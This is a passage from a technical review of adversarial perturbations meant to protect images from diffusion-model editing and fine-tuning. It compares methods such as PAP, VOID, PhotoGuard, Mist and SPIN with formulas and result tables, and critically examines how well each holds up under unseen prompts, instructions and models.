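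The distribution p(c | x, c₀) should give high probability to prompts that suit both the picture and the reference prompt. By Bayes' theorem, it is proportional to

g(c) = p(x, c₀ | c) · p(c).

Nobody can sample from this directly, so the method uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Around the peak c*, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

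log g(c) ≈ log g(c*) − ½ (c − c*)ᵀ H (c − c*),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log g at c*. There is no first-order term because the slope at a peak is zero. Taking the exponential of both sides turns this into a Gaussian with mean c* and covariance H⁻¹.

To find the mean, PAP looks for the embedding with the lowest noise-prediction error:

c* = the c that minimises the sum over t of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖².

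The search starts at c₀ and uses momentum, which smooths the gradient over successive steps:

m ← β·m + (1 − β)·∇L, then c ← c − r·m,

with β = 0.5 and r = 0.001. In effect, this is the prompt tuning of Anti-Diffusion with a real prompt as its starting point. The prior p(c) drops out, so only the starting point and the small number of steps keep c* near ordinary language.

The matrix H would have about 3.5 billion entries. Wan and colleagues assume that the Gaussian has the same variance σ² in every direction. They then choose σ² so that the Taylor expansion gives the correct difference in loss between c₀ and c*:

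σ² = ‖c₀ − c*‖² / (2 · [L(x, c₀) − L(x, c*)]).

If the loss hardly changes between the two embeddings, the formula treats many other prompts as plausible and σ² is large. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Starting from c₀, take 15 steps towards c*.
2. Draw a timestep t and noise ε at random, and compute σ² from the two losses at that t and ε.
3. Draw an embedding c from the Gaussian with mean c* and variance σ².
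4. Take a sign step of 1/255 on the picture to raise L(x + δ, c), and clip the total change to 0.05.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 50 times in all.

A combined version also fine-tunes the surrogate between rounds. With no steps towards c*, it reduces to Anti-DreamBooth, so Anti-DreamBooth is a natural baseline.

The derivation gives little reason to expect the samples to resemble real prompts. It measures the loss along a single direction, from c* to c₀, and applies the result to all 59,136 coordinates. According to Wan and colleagues, the formula's denominator was below 1 in their experiments, so σ² was larger than ‖c₀ − c*‖². Since σ² applies to each coordinate separately, a typical sample lies at least 243 times (the square root of 59,136) as far from c* as the reference prompt does. Wan and colleagues justify their Taylor expansion, which is accurate only near c*, on the grounds that the samples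 stay close to c*.

The formula can also make σ² negative, because the reference prompt may have the lower loss for a single draw of t and ε. The pseudocode has no rule for this case. The pseudocode for the combined version also multiplies the random noise by σ² where it should use σ, so the width of the distribution in the experiments is uncertain.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some sampled embeddings may not correspond to any sensible sentence. The ten prompts they used for testing fell inside the cloud of samples in a two-dimensional projection, but embeddings that are far apart in the original 59,136 dimensions can easily look close in two. It is safer to think of PAP as averaging over noisy versions of a well-chosen embedding, and to judge it by its results.

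### Results on ten prompts

In the tests, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned with DreamBooth and then given ten prompts, including the reference prompt. For faces, the other prompts included "a cyberpunk style photo of sks person" and "a caricature sketch of sks person". For paintings, they included "a photo of a lion in the style of sks painting". The table shows the CLIP similarity between generated and original images, averaged over all ten prompts. Lower scores mean better protection.

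| Images | Unprotected | AdvDM | Anti-DreamBooth | PAP | Anti-DreamBooth's reduction as a share of PAP's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces | 0.784 | 0.673 | 0.637 | 0.554 | 64% |
| VGGFace2 faces | 0.657 | 0.593 | 0.548 | 0.516 | 77% |
| WikiArt paintings | 0.772 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.564 | 60% |

PAP had the best average on all six measures and all three sets of images. But the paper's own results show that fixed-prompt perturbations have some effect on unseen prompts, although it calls them "inevitably futile" there. On CelebA-HQ, Anti-DreamBooth, a fixed-prompt method, lowered average similarity over ten prompts by 0.147. If it had had no effect on the nine unseen prompts, similarity on the remaining prompt would have had to fall by 1.47, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

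A breakdown by prompt for CelebA-HQ shows that the fixed-prompt method does lose strength. BRISQUE estimates image quality from pixel statistics, and higher scores mean worse quality. Each cell gives the unprotected score followed by the score with Anti-DreamBooth.

| Prompt | BRISQUE | CLIP similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| a photo (used for the perturbation) | 21.2 → 40.1 | 0.48 → 0.19 |
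| a dslr portrait | 25.3 → 39.0 | 0.47 → 0.26 |
| an impressionistic depiction | 27.7 → 36.7 | 0.25 → 0.30 |
| an abstract representation | 29.1 → 33.1 | 0.40 → 0.28 |
| a cyberpunk style photo | 28.5 → 35.0 | 0.30 → 0.32 |
| a realistic painting | 30.2 → 31.5 | 0.35 → 0.28 |
| a concept art | 27.9 → 32.8 | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| a headshot photo | 26.7 → 31.7 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| a caricature sketch | 31.1 → 37.7 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
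| a digital portrait | 29.0 → 36.0 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

The perturbation raised BRISQUE by 18.9 points on its own prompt and by an average of 6.4, about a third as much, on the other nine. Similarity to the prompt fell by 0.29 on its own prompt and by an average of 0.06 on the other nine, though it rose on three of them.

Similarity in meaning does not reliably predict which prompts the perturbation will still affect. It had little effect on "a headshot photo", which is almost the same request as "a photo", while images generated for "a concept art" matched their prompt much less well. This is a difficulty for a method that draws its samples from around the reference prompt.

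The effect carried over best to "a dslr portrait", where about 70% of it remained on both measures. The two studies described above also used this as their unseen prompt, so their results may overstate how well a fixed-prompt perturbation transfers to prompts in general.

For PAP itself, Wan and colleagues report only averages over prompts. PAP still outperformed the other methods when they varied the number of prompts from 4 to 20, but those results were also averages. PAP may have strengthened protection on the prompts where it was weakest, or it may have improved it slightly on every prompt, so its worst-case performance is unknown.

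Averaging over prompts barely weakened PAP on the reference prompt. In a separate test with only that prompt, PAP and Anti-DreamBooth both had a face-detection failure rate of 0.68, and their likeness scores were 0.33 and 0.34 respectively. PAP's FID was somewhat lower, at 262 against 277. In the earlier example with made-up gradients, averaging over nine settings more than halved the effect in each. The gradients for PAP's sampled embeddings probably agree much more than those did.

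PAP's clearest advantage on faces came in a test that used "t@t" instead of "sks". Anti-DreamBooth's reduction in image similarity was 43% of PAP's on CelebA-HQ, 16% on VGGFace2 and 73% on paintings. The paper does not specify whether the protector also used "t@t", so this may not be a test of an unseen prompt.

### Where PAP's advantage comes from

PAP depends heavily on a good reference prompt. When the search started from an empty prompt, image similarity on CelebA-HQ was 0.72, so the perturbation achieved only about 28% of its usual reduction. On all three sets of images, it did worse than Anti-DreamBooth with an ordinary prompt. Averaging over prompts around a poor guess was therefore less effective than using a single good prompt, and the word "agnostic" in the paper's title overstates the method's independence from the prompt.

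Anti-Diffusion starts from an empty prompt without this problem. It tunes its embedding again in every round, whereas PAP takes only a few steps at the start, which probably aren't enough to reach a useful embedding from an empty prompt.

The estimated variance seems to contribute less. Wan and colleagues compared it with adding Gaussian noise of a fixed variance to the input, presumably the prompt's embedding, and got similar results on VGGFace2.

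| Variance | LPIPS | Face-detection failure | Likeness | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 29.2 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27.0 |
| Estimated (PAP) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 35.0 |

Skipping the second-order estimate and using a variance of 5 would lose 0.03 in LPIPS and 0.02 in the failure rate. However, LPIPS is a poor measure of the value of averaging, because Anti-DreamBooth also scored 0.70 on these faces without any sampling. On BRISQUE, plain noise with a variance of 5 scored 32.8, compared with 29.0 for Anti-DreamBooth and 35.0 for PAP.

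Unlike Anti-DreamBooth, PAP moves the embedding from c₀ to c* and then samples around it. The published comparisons do not include the obvious control, a perturbation computed at c* without sampling. Anti-Diffusion's results suggest that moving the embedding could account for much of the gain.

On paintings, image similarity fell from 0.646 with no steps towards c* to 0.587 with 10, 0.564 with 15 and 0.548 with 25. More steps move c* further from c₀ but also change σ², so this comparison does not separate the effects of the two parts of the method either.

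PAP's extra computation adds little to the total run time. A complete run took 297 seconds for a set of images, compared with 288 for Anti-DreamBooth, even though one cycle with 15 steps takes 7.4 seconds instead of 0.3. This is presumably because the search for c* runs only once. However, the appendix gives 20 attack steps for the competing methods, while PAP used 50. If the comparison ran that way, part of PAP's lead may come from longer optimisation.

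### Newer tests and larger comparisons

Papers published since then have mostly repeated the narrow test. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) computed a perturbation under one prompt by targeting the middle layers of the denoising network. They tested it on six other prompts, including "a photo of sks person talking on the phone". Their main table covers the familiar "a dslr portrait of sks person", on which likeness was 0.57 with the better of their two variants and between 0.59 and 0.64 with four earlier methods. The table has no result for an unprotected model on that prompt, so it shows that the method still did better than the earlier ones but not how much of its effect carried over.

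*Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) repeated its main experiment with the same portrait prompt and found protection comparable to that of ordinary perturbations. Its system includes an integrity check that blocks generation before the model uses any prompt, so the wording cannot affect this check. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) compared many perturbations under consistent prompts, which is fair to the methods but does not test the effect of changing the prompt.

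*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest comparison, testing its own method and 24 earlier ones, all with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The scores below are averages over three kinds of fine-tuning and five sets of images. The adversary trained only on timesteps from 300 upwards, which disadvantages perturbations that act mainly at low timesteps.

| Method | Prompt used for the perturbation | FID | CLIP similarity to the original |
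|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 22.2 | 0.88 |
| Anti-Diffusion | One tuned embedding | 55.4 | 0.79 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | One fixed prompt | 69.3 | 0.77 |
| PAP | Sampled embeddings | 72.3 | 0.76 |
| VOID | One automatic caption | 404.9 | 0.53 |

PAP had a higher FID than Anti-DreamBooth in 13 of the 15 combinations of fine-tuning method and image set, but its average lead was only 3 points. Anti-DreamBooth raised FID above the random-noise level by 94% as much as PAP did. Anti-Diffusion did worse than Anti-DreamBooth, although it had clearly done better in its own paper. PAP's lead was larger when the adversary edited the pictures without fine-tuning, with an FID of 87.9 against 65.9.

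Qiu and colleagues tested three groups of prompts on a model fine-tuned with VOID's pictures, to find out whether the perturbation damages the model in general. FID rose from 24 to 415 for prompts about the protected subject, from 20 to 37 for prompts about similar things, and hardly at all for unrelated prompts. The damage therefore mainly affects the subject that the model learned. The result for the protected subject is again a single average, so even this large study does not show how much protection varies from one prompt to the next.

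VOID's strength depends little on its prompt, because the main part of its objective doesn't use one. The encoder of a latent diffusion model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the latent code, and the model samples the code as μ + σ·n, where n is Gaussian noise. The main part of VOID's objective maximises the sum of these standard deviations, so that the code becomes mostly noise.

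A second term uses a caption ĉ that another model writes for the picture. It makes the guidance signal

ε̂(zₜ, t, ĉ) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)

as uniform as possible, so that guidance can no longer steer the image towards the prompt. With the encoder term alone, the average FID over fine-tuning and editing was 366. Adding the guidance term lowered it to 350 on the model used for the optimisation, though it raised FID from 366 to 385 on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

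An adversary might weaken the encoder term with a small software change that uses μ directly instead of drawing a random code. Qiu and colleagues tested compression, purification and retraining the encoder, but not this change. Some of the damage would probably remain, since a perturbation that changes σ is likely to shift μ as well.

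## Attacking the parts of the model that no prompt changes

A protector needs to average over prompts and timesteps only if the loss depends on them. An attack on the encoder alone, like the main term of VOID, doesn't need this averaging because the encoder runs before the model uses the prompt or timestep. But the perturbation then depends on one particular encoder, and newer editors use different ones.

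### The encoder attack

The simplest version is the encoder attack in PhotoGuard, the software of Salman and colleagues. The protector picks a target latent code z*, such as the code of a plain grey picture, and solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z*‖² over all δ within the limit.

Each update takes one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. The denoising network never runs, so the formula contains no prompt, timestep or noise.

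Let Δ = E(x + δ) − E(x) be the shift the perturbation causes in the clean latent code. When someone edits the picture, the noisy code at timestep t contains √ᾱₜ · Δ, whatever the prompt and the seed. The transfer gap measured by this loss is therefore zero. But the damage to the finished edit can vary with the strength of the edit and with the prompt, which the network still follows, as in the example of the two men in wedding suits.

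In Salman and colleagues' 60 edits, the encoder attack gave a PSNR of 14.9, an SSIM of 0.58 and an FID of 131. With the scores for random noise as the baseline, its effect on these measures was 76%, 68% and 56% as large as that of their attack on the full denoising process. EditShield, a related method, has no target and, according to *DCT-Shield* (2025), pushes the latent code as far as possible from the original one.

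### Mist and the value of the diffusion loss

Mist, which Liang and Wu introduced in 2023, combines the encoder attack with AdvDM. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, write its objective as

maximise L_S(x + δ) − λ · ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖² over all δ within the limit,

where L_S is AdvDM's loss, y is a target picture and λ is a weight. Liang and Wu found that a repeating pattern works well as the target.

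*Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation* (Xue, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the AdvDM term adds by comparing Mist with an encoder attack that uses the same target pattern. The two methods differ mainly in that term. All perturbations had a limit of 16/255 and ran for 100 iterations. The table shows the FID of image variations at three increasing edit strengths.

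| Method | Weakest edit | Middle | Strongest edit | Memory | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 62 | 73 | 84 | – | – |
| AdvDM | 252 | 254 | 297 | 16 GB | 65 s |
| Encoder attack | 342 | 369 | 375 | 8 GB | 30 s |
| Mist | 347 | 367 | 372 | 16 GB | 65 s |
| AdvDM with score distillation | 243 | 257 | 299 | 8 GB | 30 s |
| The same, lowering the loss | 206 | 220 | 232 | 8 GB | 30 s |

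Adding the AdvDM term doubled the memory and time needed but changed the FID by at most about 4 points, and did not always raise it. The term may be more useful against fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues rated AdvDM above Mist and the encoder attack for textual inversion, though on a rough three-star scale.

### Evidence that the encoder is the weak point

Xue and colleagues argue that even AdvDM, which aims at the denoising network, works mainly by fooling the encoder. They give three observations:

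- After an attack with AdvDM, PhotoGuard or Mist, the largest change in the latent code could be about ten times the largest change in the pixels, with both put on a common scale.
- Decoding the perturbed latent code directly, without any denoising, produced the same kinds of flaws as a full edit, such as garish colours or the target pattern.
- When they skipped the encoder and perturbed the latent code itself, the attack failed. The network's noise predictions stayed reasonable even with a limit nearly ten times the one for pixels.

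The last observation is the most direct, but it covers only one kind of attack. Xue and colleagues raised the noise-prediction loss at randomly drawn timesteps, and the same strategy hardly harmed edits with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in Chen and colleagues' tests. A better choice of timesteps or loss might have worked against the denoising network too.

Their faster version of AdvDM provides further evidence. By the chain rule, the gradient of AdvDM's loss with respect to the picture is proportional to the average of

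(ε̂ − ε) · ∂ε̂/∂zₜ · ∂zₜ/∂x.

The middle factor is expensive because it requires a backward pass through the denoising network. Score distillation, a technique from text-to-3D generation, replaces this factor with the identity, leaving

(ε̂ − ε) · ∂zₜ/∂x.

The denoising network still runs forwards to produce ε̂, but only the encoder needs a backward pass. The FID stayed within 10 points of ordinary AdvDM's, while the attack used half the memory and less than half the time. The attack therefore doesn't require computing how the denoising network responds to small changes in its input. Because it still draws timesteps at random, it is no less dependent on the setting than AdvDM.

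Xue and colleagues also reversed the sign of the update, so that the perturbation made noise prediction easier. This also spoiled the edits, by blurring them. If raising and lowering the loss both work, the loss probably isn't what matters, and many large shifts of the latent code may be enough to spoil an edit. The blurring version had the lowest FID of all the attacks, yet 53 survey participants ranked its protection highest, with 4.34 points out of 5 compared with 3.23 for the encoder attack. The encoder attack's large FID lead may therefore reflect its conspicuous target pattern more than how well it protects.

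### Models without an encoder

If the encoder is the weak point, diffusion models that work directly on pixels should be hard to attack, and Xue and Chen found that they were. They computed perturbations separately for each model by raising its noise-prediction loss, then measured the FID of edits made with the same model. The results below are for a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Model | Works on | FID, original picture | FID, perturbed picture |
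|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent codes | 44 | 225 |
| DiT | Latent codes | 131 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 86 |

DiT uses a transformer as its denoising network, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a U-Net, an older design. The attack worked on both, so the design of the denoising network doesn't explain the difference. Xue and Chen suggest that training on noisy inputs makes the network robust to small changes, while the encoder amplifies them.

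Two stronger attacks, including PhotoGuard's attack on full denoising, also failed on pixel-space models in 2024. All of these methods came from work on latent models, so an attack designed for pixel-space models might do better. But pixel-space models have no encoder, so a protector has no component to attack that runs before the prompt, timestep and other conditions are introduced. Averaging over timesteps and noise did not help on these models.

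An adversary can also purify a protected picture with a pixel-space model before editing it with a latent model such as Stable Diffusion. For pictures protected with AdvDM at 16/255, this lowered the FID of the edits from 297 to 161, about the same as the 166 for unprotected pictures. Purifying with a latent model instead left the FID at 300, presumably because the picture first had to pass through a vulnerable encoder.

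### One perturbation for every picture

In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a single perturbation for all pictures. It plants a concept, such as a tiger, which the model then detects in place of the real subject. The attack targets the outputs of cross-attention, which do depend on the prompt, so it has to find a perturbation that still works when the prompt changes.

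Let C_ℓ(x, c) be the output of cross-attention layer ℓ for picture x and prompt c. The target consists of a picture x* of the planted concept and a prompt c* that names it. The protector solves

minimise the mean of L_inj + L_sup over pairs of a picture x and its caption c, over all δ within the limit.

The injection loss is

L_inj = Σ_ℓ ‖C_ℓ(x + δ, c*) − C_ℓ(x*, c*)‖²

and it makes the network respond to "tiger" as if the protected picture showed one. The suppression loss is

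L_sup = −Σ_ℓ ‖C_ℓ(x + δ, c) − C_ℓ(x, c)‖²

and it moves the response to the picture's own caption away from what it would have been.

Training used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a perturbation limit of 10/255 and 20 passes through 10,000 captioned images. Each of the 200,000 updates summed gradients over the same five timesteps. The choice of timesteps hardly affected LPIPS, which was 0.606 with the standard set, 0.600 with lower timesteps and 0.597 with higher ones.

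Averaging over captions also seems to contribute little. Captions enter only through L_sup, and training without it lowered LPIPS from 0.606 to 0.585. A version trained on random jigsaw patterns, without photographs or captions, still reached 0.557. The target concept also appeared in example edits with an empty prompt. The perturbation evidently changes the latent code so that the network treats it as the target under many prompts.

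### Tests with other kinds of prompt

Lee and colleagues compared their perturbation with methods that optimise for each picture separately. The main test used 500 generated pictures of people, animals and vehicles, an edit strength of 0.8 and short prompts such as "A cat on the sand". In a second test, GPT-4 expanded the prompts into detailed descriptions. In a third, prompts for changing the background left out the subject, such as "at the beach" instead of "A woman at the beach". The researchers call these prompts noun-free, although they can still contain nouns such as "beach".

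The last three columns show how much each method lowered the CLIP similarity between the original picture and its edit, compared with edits of unprotected pictures. Larger numbers mean better protection. Semantic Attack disrupts the cross-attention maps for a single picture.

| Method | Limit | LPIPS, short prompts | Drop, short prompts | Drop, long prompts | Drop, subject left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
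| Encoder attack | 16/255 | 0.584 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.111 |
| Full-denoising attack | 16/255 | 0.552 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Semantic Attack | 16/255 | 0.490 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| Universal perturbation | 10/255 | 0.606 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.113 |

Longer prompts barely weakened the encoder attack, as its formula would suggest. The universal perturbation lost about 30% of its effect and the full-denoising attack about 44%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the encoder attack again lost less than the universal perturbation, but the difference was smaller. Leaving the subject out of the prompt didn't weaken any of the methods by this measure, perhaps because the prompt then gives the model less help in restoring the subject.

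Surprisingly, one perturbation for all pictures can match methods that tailor theirs to each picture and have a larger limit. Under the same loss and limit, the best perturbation for one picture is at least as good as a universal one, because the universal one is among the candidates. The good result must therefore come from the new losses or the much longer optimisation, since the picture-by-picture methods had only 100 iterations. Lee and colleagues did not run their own losses on individual pictures, which would have separated these effects.

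The losses matter. When Lee and colleagues trained a universal version of the encoder attack on the same data with the same limit, it reached an LPIPS of only 0.452. On real photographs, the universal perturbation and the ordinary encoder attack scored about the same, with LPIPS of 0.609 and 0.605.

Once trained, the universal perturbation takes almost no time to apply, whereas the encoder attack takes 8 seconds per picture on a graphics card and the full-denoising attack takes 212. The universal perturbation can fail when the picture already resembles the planted concept, as a bear resembles a tiger. If many pictures share one perturbation, an adversary who has one picture both with and without protection can subtract to find the perturbation and then remove it from the others. Lee and colleagues reply that protectors can train many different perturbations. They show that perturbations with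 five different targets all work, but don't test whether an adversary can recover one.

### The cost of depending on an encoder

InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 use essentially the same encoder. In Xue and colleagues' examples, perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 carried over very well to versions 1.5 and 2.1. This helps people protect pictures against those models, but it is little evidence of how well perturbations transfer to a different encoder.

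Stable Diffusion 3 is a harder test because it has a newly trained encoder, which describes each location with 16 numbers instead of 4, and a transformer as its denoising network. Lee and colleagues tested perturbations from version 1.5 on it. For the encoder attack, the drop in CLIP similarity shrank from 0.067 to 0.035, so about half the effect remained. For the universal perturbation, it shrank from 0.071 to 0.048, so about two thirds remained. The planted concept was no longer clearly recognisable in the edits. Because the encoder and the denoising network both changed, the test can't separate their contributions to the loss.

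The results on FLUX, another transformer model with its own encoder, are mixed. In inpainting, the universal perturbation had an LPIPS of 0.489, almost the same as the 0.488 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. But PSNR was 20.6, compared with 17.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which indicates weaker protection. LPIPS may be misleading here because the parts of the picture that the model keeps can still contain the perturbation, which produces an LPIPS of 0.355 even before any edit.

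Nasery and colleagues describe latent editors as f(x) = g(E(x)), where E is the encoder and g is everything after it. Changing the prompt alters only g, but changing the editor can also alter E. In their survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues treat unseen models as the hardest test of a protection method.

### How much protection can be recovered

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, developed TDAE, an addition to existing attacks that should help them carry over to unseen editors. One part of it favours perturbations in flat regions of the loss, by solving

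minimise −L(x + δ) + λ · ‖∇L(x + δ)‖ over all δ within the limit.

The idea is that if the loss changes little when the perturbation changes slightly, it may also change little when the model changes. To avoid computing second derivatives, TDAE compares the gradient at the current perturbation with the gradient a small step further on.

The other part of TDAE works on the prompt. At regular intervals, TDAE holds the picture fixed and searches for a small change to the prompt's embedding that makes the edit succeed again. It then resumes optimising the picture against the changed embedding. The objective is therefore to handle the worst case in the neighbourhood of one prompt. The encoder attack has no prompt, so it can use only the flatness part.

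The tests covered 100 pictures and three editors. The table shows LPIPS for edits made with Stable Diffusion 3, depending on which model the protector used to compute the perturbation.

| Perturbation computed on | Encoder attack | With flatness part | Semantic Attack | With full TDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.380 | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.457 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.326 | 0.340 | 0.363 | 0.379 |
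| InstructPix2Pix | 0.322 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.366 |

When the perturbation was computed on a different model, the encoder attack's score fell by 0.054 to 0.057 and Semantic Attack's by 0.059 to 0.073. TDAE recovered between 18% and 27% of these losses. But it raised Semantic Attack's score on the known editor even more than on the unseen one, so the gap between the two grew. TDAE therefore made Semantic Attack stronger overall but no less dependent on the model. The table has no score for random noise, so it doesn't show how much real protection was left on the unseen editor.

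The encoder attack gives a rough idea of how precise these scores are. InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.4 share an encoder, so the attack should produce nearly the same perturbation on either one. But the two perturbations' LPIPS scores differed by 0.015 when the adversary edited with InstructPix2Pix, and by 0.029 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. TDAE's gains were small by comparison, between 0.010 and 0.017, when perturbations made on other models were tested on Stable Diffusion 3. However, TDAE improved LPIPS for every attack and every pair of models tested.

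## Tests on editing instructions the perturbation has not seen

The encoder attack produces the same perturbation whatever instruction the adversary types, but the model can still follow that instruction. To prevent that as well, a protector can optimise the perturbation against the finished edit, which means choosing an instruction before the adversary does. Few papers measure how well such a perturbation works under other instructions. Most of the evidence comes from the benchmark that Gu and colleagues built to test SPIN.

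### Attacking the finished edit

The stronger of the two attacks by Salman and colleagues is the purest fixed-setting attack on editing. Let f(x, c) be the finished edit of picture x under prompt c, for a given seed. The protector picks a target picture y, such as a plain grey square, and solves

minimise ‖f(x + δ, c) − y‖² over all δ within the limit.

Each update generates an edit, measures its distance from the target, and backpropagates through the denoising steps and the encoder to the pixels. Because the prompt is part of f, this optimisation can produce a perturbation that overrides it. In the tennis example, the edit still put the two men in wedding suits after the encoder attack, but not after the full-denoising attack. But the objective contains only prompt c, so the attack does not optimise the perturbation to override other prompts.

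The attack also takes a lot of time and memory. Computing the gradient requires keeping the intermediate results of every denoising step in memory, and a 40 GB graphics card could not hold them all. Salman and colleagues therefore sent the gradient through only a few steps. Gu and colleagues measured 311 seconds per picture for this attack and 8.4 seconds for the encoder attack. *Optimization-Free Image Immunization Against Diffusion-Based Editing* (2024) reports over ten minutes and at least 15 GB of memory.

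*Distraction is All You Need* (Lo, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) introduced Semantic Attack, which saves memory by targeting cross-attention instead of the finished edit. The attack weakens attention in the parts of the picture that the prompt refers to. The protector still has to supply a prompt, and a perturbation made with the prompt "dog" may not weaken attention to the lawn when someone edits the picture with the prompt "lawn".

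EditShield sometimes appears in the same category, and Gu and colleagues describe it as shifting "instruction-conditioned" representations. Its formula contains no instruction, however. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *EditShield*, solve

maximise the mean of ‖E(h(x + δ)) − E(x)‖² − β · ‖δ‖², with h drawn at random,

where h is a slight blur, a rotation by five degrees or a crop, and β is a weight that keeps the perturbation faint. EditShield is therefore an encoder attack that averages over image transformations.

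Chen, Jin and colleagues tested EditShield on 100 pictures with four types of instruction: adding an object, replacing one, changing the background and changing the style. They also had ChatGPT write four paraphrases of each instruction, such as "make it burn" for "make it on fire". Edits of protected pictures scored lower than edits of unprotected ones in every case, and the effect was largest for adding and replacing objects. These tests measure how much the damage varies between instructions, but not whether a perturbation optimised for one instruction works less well on others, because EditShield doesn't use an instruction when it optimises the perturbation.

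### How SPIN works

SPIN also targets the finished edit under one instruction, but it estimates that edit without running the whole denoising process. If the network predicts noise ε̂ in the noisy code zₜ, rearranging the noising formula gives an estimate of the clean code:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.

For a flow-matching model, which predicts a direction v̂, the estimate is ẑ₀ = zₜ − t · v̂. Early in denoising, even a perfect network could only return the average of all the clean codes compatible with zₜ, so the estimate captures the layout of the edit better than its details.

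The procedure has five steps:

1. Edit the unprotected picture once under instruction c, and store the finished latent code z_ref.
2. Start to edit the protected picture under c, but stop after the first sampling step.
3. Add K different samples of random noise to produce K versions of the next state.
4. Estimate the finished code ẑ₀ from each version.
5. Take a sign step on the picture to raise the average of 1 − cos(ẑ₀, z_ref).

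Steps 2 to 5 run 20 times with the same noise samples, K = 4 and a step size of 1/255. InstructPix2Pix normally uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, and Gu and colleagues double that noise. The sampler for Stable Diffusion 3 adds none, so they replace one of its steps with a random version. In theory, a correction term keeps the distribution of the noisy codes the same. The optimisation takes 16 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 3, about a twentieth of the time the full-denoising attack takes.

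Gu and colleagues reason that different instructions send denoising along different paths, so a perturbation that works on several neighbouring paths should depend less on any one of them. But all K continuations use the same instruction, so SPIN is expectation-based for noise but fixed-setting for the instruction. It can help with new instructions only if random noise changes the path in some of the ways a new instruction does.

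### The benchmark

The benchmark contains 500 pictures, including landscapes, artworks, news photographs and portraits, from the image-editing dataset Pico-Banana. Methods that need an instruction use the picture's original one. Gu and colleagues then edit each protected picture under that instruction and under five others with different meanings. For one landscape, the new instructions were to change the colour of the leaves, add mist, alter the lighting, insert a rainbow and turn the picture into a watercolour.

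All perturbations stay within 8/255. Both conditions use new seeds, so a change from familiar to unfamiliar noise doesn't confound the comparison between original and new instructions. The success rate is the share of edits that two AI judges both rate as failures. Each cell gives the result under the original instruction, then the average under the five new ones.

| Method | LPIPS, Stable Diffusion 3 | LPIPS, InstructPix2Pix | Success rate, Stable Diffusion 3 | Success rate, InstructPix2Pix |
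|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder attack | 0.325 → 0.301 | 0.559 → 0.549 | 58% → 67% | 83% → 82% |
| EditShield | 0.318 → 0.295 | 0.420 → 0.383 | 60% → 50% | 77% → 79% |
| Full-denoising attack | 0.395 → 0.299 | 0.509 → 0.449 | 66% → 64% | 83% → 81% |
| Semantic Attack | 0.454 → 0.466 | 0.497 → 0.481 | 68% → 58% | 86% → 82% |
| AdvDM | 0.539 → 0.522 | 0.439 → 0.418 | 84% → 68% | 85% → 82% |
| Mist | 0.525 → 0.507 | 0.506 → 0.494 | 56% → 66% | 86% → 83% |
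| SPIN | 0.673 → 0.570 | 0.697 → 0.554 | 90% → 85% | 94% → 91% |

### The penalty for optimising under one instruction

On Stable Diffusion 3, the full-denoising attack's LPIPS fell by 0.096 under the new instructions. LPIPS also fell by 0.024 for the encoder attack and by 0.022 for EditShield, neither of which uses an instruction, so the new instructions themselves must produce edits that differ less. Subtracting the encoder attack's 0.024 leaves a fall of about 0.07 due to optimising under a single instruction.

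That is as large as the full-denoising attack's lead over the encoder attack under the original instruction, which was 0.070. Under new instructions the two attacks were level, at 0.299 and 0.301. A protector who spent five extra minutes per picture on the full-denoising attack would have gained no extra protection against an adversary who used a different instruction.

Comparing the attacks with random noise changes the estimate of how much effect they lose under new instructions. A random perturbation scored 0.280 in a test that appears to use the original instructions, so the full-denoising attack scored only 0.115 higher than random noise on those instructions. The paper gives no score for random noise under new instructions. If that score stayed at 0.280, the full-denoising attack kept 16% of its effect. If it fell by 0.024, as the encoder attack's score did, the full-denoising attack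 kept 38%. By the same calculation, SPIN kept between 74% and 80%.

SPIN therefore has the best score under new instructions and also one of the largest gaps. Its LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 3 fell by 0.103, slightly more than the full-denoising attack's did, but it started much higher.

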